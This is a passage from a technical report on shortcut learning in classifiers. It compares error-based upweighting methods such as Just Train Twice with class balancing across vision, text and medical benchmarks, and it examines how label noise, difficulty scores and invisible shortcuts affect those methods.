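| MetaShift | Cat (mostly indoors) or dog (mostly outdoors) | 82.1% | 82.6% | 72.6% | 80.5% |
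| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object, tested on new backgrounds | 76.8% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 77.7% |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object in six settings | 40.0% | 32.2% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal, tested on new subtypes | 5.7% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| CheXpert | Any abnormality in a chest X-ray | 41.7% | 60.4% | 13.7% | 73.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | The same, at another hospital | 68.5% | 66.6% | 62.1% | 68.9% |
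| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia, with X-rays from both hospitals | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| MIMICNotes | Death, predicted from clinical notes | 24.2% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 67.1% |
| Average | | 49.9% | 55.0% | 47.0% | 57.1% |

(These figures and averages use the detailed results for each dataset. The paper's summary table has different numbers for MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17, which do not match the worst-group columns, so its published averages are not comparable with these.)

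Just Train Twice gained 5.1 points over ERM on average, but the gain came entirely from MIMICNotes, CheXpert and CelebA, and the other datasets showed a net loss. In each of those three, one class makes up at least 85% of the data, and class-balanced sampling gained more than Just Train Twice. The method made little difference on most of the other datasets, but it clearly hurt performance on NICO++, where some combinations of object and setting never occur in the training data. Upweighting cannot add these missing examples. Class balancing did even worse on NICO++.

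MetaShift is probably the cleanest test of a shortcut in the list, because its classes are nearly equal in size. Just Train Twice gained half a point there, which is within the noise, and Learning from Failure lost 9.5 points. Learning from Failure scored below ERM on eight of the twelve datasets.

The weak result on Waterbirds is surprising because that dataset has by far the strongest shortcut of those Yang and colleagues measured, and Just Train Twice had originally gained 14 points on it. Yang and colleagues' search may never have included a suitable first model. They always trained that model for at least a fifth of the full run, at a learning rate at least ten times the one Liu and colleagues used. Their first model moved at least twice as far as the original on Waterbirds and nearly 50 times as far on CelebA, measured crudely as updates multiplied by learning rate. Without a heavy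 penalty, it had probably begun to fit the counterexamples by the end of that training.

So the benchmark tests Just Train Twice as someone might run it with a standard hyperparameter search, and the results may be well below the best the method can do. They are still informative, because a user can't know the right search range in advance.

Retraining the last layer with balanced classes did better on Waterbirds, reaching 89.0% without group labels. The retraining data probably gave it an unintended advantage. Yang and colleagues describe the method as retraining on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

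Just Train Twice loses its advantage if the validation set also lacks group labels. Over the nine datasets with reliable summary figures, it averaged 61.2% when tuned by worst-class accuracy, compared with 62.3% for ERM, 52.7% for Learning from Failure and 67.0% for class-balanced sampling.

### Medical data

The groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR combine the label with the patient's race and sex. Neither attribute predicts the label well in these datasets, so there is little demographic shortcut to correct. In CheXpert, where 90% of the X-rays belong to one class, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 18.7 points and class-balanced sampling raised it by 31.3. In MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are much closer to balanced, Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points and class-balanced sampling raised it by 0.4.

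Learning from Failure made performance much worse on CheXpert. Its average accuracy was 22% on a two-class task, and it tended to rank the X-rays in the wrong order. Presumably it gave so much weight to the examples that were hard for its first model that the final model learned little from the rest.

On MIMICNotes, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 41.7 points but lowered average accuracy from 91% to 71%. Precision, the share of patients predicted to die who did die, fell from about 60% with ERM to 23%, so roughly three out of four warnings were false. Class-balanced sampling had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice and somewhat higher precision, at 31%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision across many methods and datasets, and they argue against judging a medical model by worst-group accuracy alone.

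CXRMultisite is the only one of the four medical datasets with a deliberate shortcut. About 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, and fewer than 2% of all the X-rays show pneumonia. ERM labeled essentially everyone healthy and was 98.3% accurate. Just Train Twice corrected for the class imbalance enough to detect pneumonia, and its published accuracies imply that it found about 70% of the cases. But its worst-group accuracy was zero, which suggests that it still relied on the shortcut and missed every case from the hospital where pneumonia was rare.

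A newer medical benchmark shows how much knowing the shortcut can help. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, selected training images so that the shortcut matched the label in 95% of them. Class balancing could not have helped, because the classes were already equally common. In one task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, it had to detect drusen deposits in retinal scans, and the shortcut was an artificial distortion of the image.

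They then tested the networks on data in which the correlation was reversed. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. Sampling the rare combinations of label and shortcut more often raised AUROC from 46% to 84% on the X-rays and from 74% to 90% on the retinal scans. Overall performance also rose, from 79% to 88% on the ordinary CheXpert test set.

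These gains required shortcut labels for all the training images. Müller and Berens did not test whether a first model's errors could replace those labels. Their design has a strong shortcut and balanced classes, so it would test this much better than most of the benchmarks above.

### Newer comparisons

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure as baselines. They trained every network from random weights and chose the settings by class-balanced accuracy on data like the training data, without group labels. Two of their datasets are new to this report. Camelyon consists of tissue slides that may contain tumors, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from a fourth. FMoW consists of satellite images that the model classifies by land use. Its test images come from a later period than its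 training images, and accuracy is measured on the region where the model does worst.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 28.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 31.0% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
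| Camelyon | 78.3% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

Just Train Twice helped on FMoW and slightly on CivilComments, made no real difference on Waterbirds, and lowered performance on CelebA and Camelyon. FMoW is the most encouraging result for error-based upweighting in this comparison, because Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure each raised accuracy by about four points there, while class balancing lowered it. On Camelyon, Just Train Twice also lost 7 points on slides from the training hospitals. A model's errors on those slides may have little to do with its errors at a fourth hospital.

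The generative classifier in the last column learns what the inputs in each class look like and picks the class that makes a new input most probable. It has to account for the whole image, so it cannot stop learning once the background predicts the label. It scored highest on all five datasets without upweighting any examples. The difference is large on Waterbirds, where ordinary networks trained from random weights barely learn to recognize the birds, and upweighting the examples they misclassify does not change that.

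Researchers have also tried keeping only the hard examples instead of upweighting them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, used several measures of difficulty to select small subsets of ten datasets with known shortcuts. Some measures picked out counterexamples much better than chance, but others depended heavily on the dataset. Ranking examples by how often a network learned and then forgot them gave an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking, but on MetaShift it gave 35.9%, compared with 30.4%. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that favoring difficult examples could produce a subset with a weaker shortcut, but that training on it did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst group.

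## Mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples among the errors

The table lists five reasons a first model misclassifies training examples, with illustrations from the Waterbirds task. Only one of them involves a shortcut that predicts the wrong label.

| Reason for the error | Illustration | Likely effect of extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut points to the wrong label | A clearly visible duck in a forest | Weakens the shortcut, as intended |
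| The label is wrong | A gull on water, labeled "landbird" | Teaches the final model the mistake |
| The example is ambiguous | A distant silhouette that could be either kind of bird | Adds noise, since the image doesn't settle the answer |
| The class or subtype is rare | A species with only a few photographs | Helps with that class or species, whatever the background |
| The core feature is hard to see | A duck on water, mostly hidden by reeds | Can strengthen the shortcut |

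Models can make more errors on rare examples because they are rare, even without a shortcut. *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, a 2011 study of decision trees, compared error rates on the rarer and the more common class in 26 datasets. The error rate averaged 41.4% for the rarer class and 10.1% for the more common one, and it was higher for the rarer class in every dataset.

Just Train Twice gives the same weight to all the errors, whether the examples are mislabelled, ambiguous or rare. The mislabelled examples do the most damage, because the final model learns something false from them.

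### How a few wrong labels take over the error set

Suppose a dataset has two classes and 10,000 examples, of which 1% are counterexamples to the shortcut and 2% are mislabelled. If the first model's predictions disagree with the labels on all of these, its error set contains about 100 counterexamples and 200 mislabelled examples, or two mislabelled examples for each counterexample.

The exact numbers differ slightly if the first model follows only the shortcut. About two counterexamples will have wrong labels, and the shortcut agrees with those labels, so the model appears to get them right. The table shows what happens to the rest with an upweight factor of 50.

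| Kind of example | Number | Weight after upweighting | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 9,702 | 9,702 | 39.6% |
| Aligned, wrong label | 198 | 9,900 | 40.4% |
| Counterexample, correct label | 98 | 4,900 | 20.0% |
| Counterexample, wrong label | 2 | 2 | 0.0% |

Wrong labels have gone from 2% of the data to 40% of the weight. A final model that used only the core feature would agree with the labels on 59.6% of the weight, slightly less than the 60.4% for a model that always predicted the opposite of what the shortcut indicates. With an upweight factor of 100, more than half of the weight has wrong labels, so a perfect classifier would score below 50%.

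Label errors on this scale are common. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit that found errors in 30% of 1,000 examples sampled from a Google dataset of emotions in text. Another audit reported errors in up to 37% of all annotations in MS COCO, a widely used image collection.

### The same weakness in boosting

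Freund and Schapire had noticed that AdaBoost gives its largest weights to mislabeled examples. In 2008 Long and Servedio proved that random label errors can defeat a whole family of boosting methods. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates their theorem. It covers methods that minimize a convex potential function, which is a smooth, convex, decreasing function φ of the margin m. AdaBoost uses the first of these and LogitBoost, a close relative, the second:

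$$\phi(m) = e^{-m}, \qquad \phi(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

For any such function φ and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 1/2, there is a learning problem on which minimizing φ over the noisy data gives a classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

The slope of a convex decreasing potential function never gets flatter as the margin falls, so a mislabeled example far on the wrong side of the boundary influences training at least as much as one near it. At a margin of −5, an example's influence is 148 times what it is at zero under AdaBoost's potential, and twice as strong under LogitBoost's. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a method with a non-convex potential, withstood the noise better.

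The theorem proves only that each function does badly on some problem, and it concerns weighted votes of simple rules, so it doesn't show that upweighting must fail on deep networks. Experiments on that question are still discouraging.

### Just Train Twice with wrong labels

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) compares several methods, including its own, END, on Waterbirds and CelebA with a random share of the labels flipped. The comparison uses worst-group accuracy.

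| Dataset | Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
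| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

ERM hardly changed, while Just Train Twice fell below it on Waterbirds at 10% noise. At 20% noise, Just Train Twice's *average* accuracy was 13.5%, far worse than guessing. This fits the arithmetic above. Flipping 20% of the labels gives 959 wrong ones. If the first model misclassified all of those and about 200 other images, any upweight factor above 5 would put more than half of the weight on wrong labels.

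Wrong labels made Learning from Failure's performance collapse on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. With the original labels, the method had gained only 2.3 points over ERM on Waterbirds, so it presumably had too little effect there for wrong labels to matter.

END selects examples by the entropy of the first model's prediction instead of by its errors:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the model is undecided, and it doesn't depend on the label. Suppose the first model is 97% sure that an image of a landbird on land shows a landbird, but the image is mislabelled "waterbird". The loss is 3.5 and the entropy is 0.13. For a counterexample to the shortcut, a correctly labelled landbird on water, the model gives "landbird" 40%, so the loss is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.67. The mislabelled image therefore ranks above the counterexample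 by loss but below it by entropy.

Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many binary features. Wrong labels are more common among the examples with the highest loss than in the whole dataset, but no more common among those with the highest entropy.

But entropy works only if the first model is uncertain when the shortcut and the core feature conflict. A model that relied on the background alone would misclassify the landbird on water as confidently as it classified the aligned images. The first model therefore needs to be nearly the opposite of Lee and colleagues' model, which they wanted to be as biased as possible. To prevent overconfidence, Oh and colleagues reward uncertain predictions and average the model's predictions over many snapshots from training. They also use a loss proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label, so that the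 model doesn't memorize wrong labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, counterexamples made up as much as 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the data.

They also tested the methods on data with natural noise, where the task was to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20 on one dataset, while END lowered it to 0.79. Testing on natural noise matters because random label flips are a crude imitation of real mistakes, which probably fall more often on ambiguous examples.

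### Removing or repairing suspect labels

A simpler idea is to keep Just Train Twice but clean the error set first. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, do this for two language tasks. For each training example they take the vector x of features that the first model computes just before its output, and measure how far it lies from the average for its labeled class:

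$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(x-\mu_y)}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the class average and $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance, which describes how the class spreads in each direction. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the class varies little. The method removes errors whose distance exceeds a cutoff from the error set, then trains the final model with extra weight on the remaining errors.

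The two tasks were MultiNLI and FEVER. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Negation words are the shortcut in both tasks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | FEVER | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.6% (87.8%) | 72.0% (84.9%) |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5% (86.8%) | 75.5% (83.0%) |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 50.2% (87.4%) | 77.3% (83.0%) |

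The gains are small but statistically significant for the worst group on MultiNLI and for average accuracy on FEVER. When Chen and colleagues read random samples by hand, they found 24 annotation errors among 100 FEVER outliers and one among 100 other examples. On MultiNLI the counts were 10 and 4. One FEVER pair was labelled "supports" although the song's date was 1968 in the claim and 1998 in the evidence.

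The distance does find mislabeled examples, but at least three quarters of the outliers were labeled correctly. Some of those may be the unusual examples that most need extra weight, and distance can't distinguish them from the mislabeled ones. It is also unclear why the method helps where it does. It removed almost no outliers from the MultiNLI group that improved, neutral pairs with a negation word. Most of the outliers it removed were pairs labeled as entailment, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these had been distorting the boundaries between the classes.

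Another approach is to correct the labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, let each example's nearest neighbors in the network's feature space vote on its label. They then apply one of two methods that retrain only the last layer. RAD upweights the errors of a heavily penalized linear classifier. SELF is LaBonte and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on the errors with the highest loss. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

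| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after the vote | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF after the vote | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |

SELF is more fragile because it keeps only the errors with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have wrong labels. Stromberg and colleagues also explain why using a noise-robust loss for the first model doesn't help. The less that model fits wrong labels, the more often its predictions disagree with them, which adds the mislabelled examples to the error set.

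A vote could erase counterexamples if a waterbird on land had mostly landbirds for neighbors. The Waterbirds results barely test this risk, because the retraining images came from the evenly split validation set. CelebA's retraining data contain the shortcut, and RAD after the vote still scored 83.2% there with 10% of the labels flipped, compared with 83.9% on the original labels. But the features came from a network trained on clean labels, which made the neighbors more reliable than they might be in practice.

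Ordinary noise-robust training is also only a partial solution, because it protects large groups better than small ones. On a modified set of small photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found that such methods kept the larger group's predicted probabilities reliable until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the smaller group's became less reliable even when few labels were wrong.

Methods that use group labels are similarly vulnerable to errors in those labels. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, also from 2024, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues calculate the effect on balancing. Suppose the classes are equally common and 95% of examples are aligned, so each of the two counterexample groups makes up 2.5% of the data. Balancing should raise each group's share to 25%, but if 10% of the shortcut annotations are wrong, their formula gives only about 8%.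 Error-based methods don't use these annotations, and once 10% of them were wrong, RAD beat the methods that use them on CelebA. Which approach is safer depends on whether the class labels or the group labels are more reliable.

### Which members of the error set matter

The original Waterbirds labels are clean enough for Just Train Twice to work, even though more than half of its error set consisted of aligned examples. To test what the aligned examples and the counterexamples each contributed, Liu and colleagues used the removal and same-group swap mentioned earlier, and also drew random replacements from a wider pool of either all aligned examples or all counterexamples.

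The counts below use the earlier estimate of the error set. Those for the random replacements are expected values. The last column is worst-group accuracy, which Liu and colleagues only plotted for some of the tests.

| Error set | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds' share of final weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 68 | 136 | 4 | 64% | 86.7% |
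| Swapped within each group | 49 | 68 | 136 | 4 | 64% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds on water removed | 49 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 36% | 80.7% |
| Counterexamples replaced | 27 | 90 | 136 | 4 | 57% | Slightly lower |
| Aligned examples replaced | 49 | 68 | 32 | 108 | 30% | Much lower |
| Both replaced | 27 | 90 | 32 | 108 | 23% | Low |

Swapping examples within each group preserves the group sizes and therefore the class balance, but replacing the aligned examples at random changes both. About 97% of the aligned images in the error set were waterbirds, compared with 23% of all aligned images, so random replacement replaces most of them with landbirds on land. If both halves are replaced, waterbirds fall back to 23% of the weight, their share of the original data.

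Liu and colleagues attributed the drop to the method finding particularly informative examples, though they also mention class balance as a possible cause. The swap within groups better supports class balance. If the selected images of waterbirds on water had been especially informative, replacing them with random ones from the same group should have lowered performance by more than 0.7 points.

However, the swap is a weak test for the worst group. The error set already contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so a random 49 would include about 43 of the same images. For the waterbirds on water, only about 18 of the 136 would be the same. The test therefore shows that the choice of aligned images hardly mattered, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the choice of waterbirds on land mattered.

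### What difficulty scores can separate

An error set records one moment in training. *Dataset Cartography*, a 2020 paper on diagnosing datasets, follows each example across all E epochs. It uses the mean and the standard deviation of the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the example's label after epoch e:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \text{confidence})^2}$$

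Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. As *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains, easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and are the most numerous. Ambiguous examples have high variability, and *Dataset Cartography* found them useful for high performance. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and were often data errors.

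Some made-up numbers show what this adds to a single snapshot.

| Example | Probability of its label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical aligned example | 0.80, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Counterexample, learned late | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Wrong label | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

After the second epoch, the error set would contain both the counterexample and the mislabelled example. By the fifth, the map separates them, unless the network fails to learn the counterexample or memorizes the wrong label. In the first case the counterexample looks mislabelled, and in the second the mislabelled example looks like a counterexample learned late. "Ambiguous" describes the model's behavior, so a person might find the image clear.

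*Dissecting Sample Hardness*, a 2024 benchmark of difficulty scores, is motivated by the same concern. It sorts hardness into types and provides a framework for testing how well each score detects them.

A single number per example is even more limited. EL2N, a popular score for deciding which data to discard, is the length of the vector of differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that on two standard image datasets, discarding data by EL2N gave models about as accurate as an ideal ordering that removes wrong labels first. On Waterbirds, however, high scores seem to indicate mostly counterexamples. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, training on the tenth of the images with the highest EL2N gave 88.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 62.2% for a random tenth. Discarding high-scoring examples as likely mistakes would therefore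 improve the first kind of dataset but remove useful counterexamples from the second.

Fazla and Hashemi attribute this to the early split in their theorem, which depends on the shortcut no matter how clear the core feature is. Any score that rises with the loss splits the examples in the same way, so an ordinary bird on the wrong background can get a higher score than a very unusual bird on the right one.

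### A score in two parts

Their remedy is to measure the two difficulties with separate models. The first model is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each epoch, every example gets the weight

$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}_j \ell_j}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is its current loss. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss has a weight of 0.00005. The model thus soon ignores whatever it hasn't learned quickly.

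They then freeze this model and train a second one in a product of experts with it. An example's shortcut score is its average loss over the first model's training, and its core score is its average loss over the second's. In principle, the pair can separate cases that a single score mixes up:

| Shortcut score | Core score | Likely kind of example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clear aligned example |
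| Low | High | Aligned example whose core feature is hard to see |
| High | Low | Clear counterexample |
| High | High | Wrong label, or a counterexample that is also hard to see |

Fazla and Hashemi use the scores to choose a small training set. They split the examples into two clusters by their losses under the first model. They take examples at random from the high-loss cluster until it runs out or the quota is full, then fill any remaining places from the other cluster. For large training sets, they take the examples with the lowest core scores from it, and for small ones they sample evenly across its range of core scores to keep the data varied.

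The table gives worst-group accuracy after class-balanced ERM on a tenth of the data, except in the first row. The colored digits are 99.5% aligned, and UrbanCars-B contains images of cars.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
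| Random, with groups balanced by their true labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Two-part score | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

(The text of the paper gives the gain on Waterbirds as 11.33 points in one place and 10.44 in another. The table implies 10.8.)

The two-part score beat ERM trained on all the data by 6 to 27 points without using group labels, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, it did about as well as balancing the groups using the true group labels, so most of the gain there probably comes from the mix of groups. On MetaShift and the colored digits, it did better than balancing, so which examples are chosen within each group may matter more there, but the balanced result on the digits varied by about 14 points between runs.

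Evidence that the core score measures the core feature is weaker. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest core scores, Fazla and Hashemi compared those scores with scores from a model trained on the birds alone, and found a cosine similarity of 0.918. But all the scores are positive, and two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the images quite differently.

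Wrong labels remain a problem for the selection step. A mislabeled aligned example has a high shortcut score, and the algorithm draws at random from the cluster of examples with high shortcut scores, without using the core score.

### Discarding hard examples that contain the shortcut

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) appears to contradict the advice to upweight. As Fazla and Hashemi describe its results, a few training examples with a simple shortcut and a difficult core feature can be enough to make a network rely on the shortcut. Discarding a small fraction of the examples that contain the shortcut, especially those with difficult core features, substantially improved worst-group accuracy. Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to find these examples.

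The two recommendations are about different examples, as a simple linear model shows. In this model, each example changes a feature's weight in proportion to how strongly the feature appears in that example. The numbers are again made up.

| Example | Push on the core feature | Push on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duck on water | 1 | 1 |
| Half-hidden duck on water | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clear duck in a forest | 1 | −1 |

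Upweighting the duck in the forest weakens the shortcut and strengthens the core feature. Discarding the half-hidden duck also weakens the shortcut, and it weakens the core feature only a little. Images like the half-hidden duck may influence training out of proportion to their number, because the model fits the clear examples sooner and they then stop changing the model, while the hard ones continue to change it.

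If the first model relies entirely on the shortcut, the methods don't conflict, because it uses the water to classify the half-hidden duck correctly and leaves it out of the error set. They conflict when the first model has learned some of the core feature, or favors the common class, and misclassifies that image. Upweighting then multiplies the image's push toward the shortcut by the same factor as the forest duck's push away from it. The Waterbirds error set contained more waterbirds on water than counterexamples, so this effect could have been serious. But removing the waterbirds on water made the model do worse on the worst group, which suggests that their effect on class balance mattered more.

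Such examples probably need to be discarded before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a shortcut from a small number of examples. After the original 70 epochs of training, another 70 without those examples left the networks about as dependent on the shortcut as before on all three datasets.

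## Data problems that the errors do not identify

Upweighting works only if the training set includes examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, and a dataset with a harmful shortcut may have none. Even when such examples exist, a list of errors doesn't identify the shortcut or show whether there is more than one.

### When the shortcut always works

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built a dataset with a perfect shortcut from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. The task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal chests. They selected the images so that every enlarged heart in the training and validation sets came from a front-to-back X-ray and every normal chest from a back-to-front one. (The original collection has no such perfect link.)

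| Image | Training | Validation | Test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, front to back | 143 | 21 | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal, back to front | 132 | 27 | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, back to front | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal, front to back | 0 | 0 | 28 | 39.3% |

The network classified every training image correctly, so its error set was empty. Stopping training earlier would have produced some errors, but only on aligned examples. Reweighting the images could not have helped either, because the direction of the X-ray predicts the label in every one of them.

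The problem did not show up on the validation set either, where the network classified 47 of 48 images correctly. Group labels would not have helped, because two of the four groups have no validation images and accuracy on the other two was at least 95%. The problem was visible only on the test images with the link broken.

A perfect link can also involve very few images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* added a fixed pattern of random noise to a few training images of one class. Three such images, in training sets of 50,000 or more, were enough to make networks noticeably more likely to predict that class when the noise appeared. Accuracy on test images without the noise barely changed.

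*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that if cows appear only on grass, the training data can't determine whether "cow" means the animal or the grass. A classifier can abstain when the two features suggest different labels. To do this, the method trains a network, masks the parts of each training image that the network relied on most, and trains it for one more epoch on the masked images. It then gives a prediction only when the original and retrained networks agree. This doesn't settle which feature is right, but it can flag a cow on a beach for a person to review.

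### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Someone checking the X-rays could at least have noticed the direction in which they were taken. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that people generally can't see, left in the pixels by cameras and image processing. These traces are related to what a picture shows. For example, in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

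One experiment tested the effect of linking JPEG compression to class in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. It assigned each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of each class's training images with that setting and the rest with random settings. About 45 classes share each setting, so compression narrows the possible classes but can't identify the class on its own.

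As the link became strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images. A developer whose test images came through the same pipeline would therefore have seen accuracy improve. Looking through the misclassified images would not have helped much, because the relevant difference between them and the others is invisible.

Visible shortcuts can also go unnoticed. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the validation images of cartons do. A ResNet-50 had 48% accuracy on validation cartons, compared with 76% over all classes. Many cartons were therefore misclassified, but all they had in common was the lack of a watermark, which is easy to miss. When Li and colleagues added a watermark to every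 validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

### Two worlds with the same data

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could work out the groups from the inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible in general. Their example uses colored digits with two possible labels. With 10,000 images, the counts would be:

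| | Color matches the label | Color does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches the label** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **Shape does not match** | 2,125 | 375 |

Shape predicts the label 75% of the time and color predicts it 85% of the time. At least two different situations could have produced these percentages.

In the first world, shape is the core feature and color is the shortcut. Shape matches only 75% of the labels because the labels are noisy. The images come from two sources of equal size, and color matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

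In the second world, color is the core feature, with 15% label noise, and shape is the shortcut. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

An algorithm given only images and labels cannot distinguish the two worlds. If the first model relies on color, it misclassifies the same 1,500 images in both. In the first world, these images are the counterexamples to the shortcut, and upweighting them by a factor of about 5.7 makes color useless for predicting the label, as intended. In the second world, their labels disagree with the core feature, so the same upweighting would push the final model from the core feature to the shortcut.

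The errors cannot show whether color or shape is the shortcut. Shape matches the label in 75% of the color model's errors (1,125 of 1,500) and 75% of its correct predictions (6,375 of 8,500), so shape looks reliable and color does not. If the first model had relied on shape instead, color would match the label in 85% of both its errors and its correct predictions, and shape would look unreliable. Splitting the data by a model's errors makes whichever feature that model used look unreliable.

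Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions and tested them on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Color is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with the true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |
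| Using only the core feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Each of the three methods without source labels did badly in one of the two worlds. XRM had the same trouble when color was the core feature. The problem extends beyond this example. Lin and colleagues define the core features as the direct causes of the label, and they prove that for any such data, some other process would generate the same inputs and labels but have part of the shortcut among its core features.

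### What breaks the tie

In this example, knowing which source each image came from is enough to tell the two worlds apart. In the first world, shape matches the label at the same rate in both sources, but color matches it at different rates. In the second world, shape and color are swapped.

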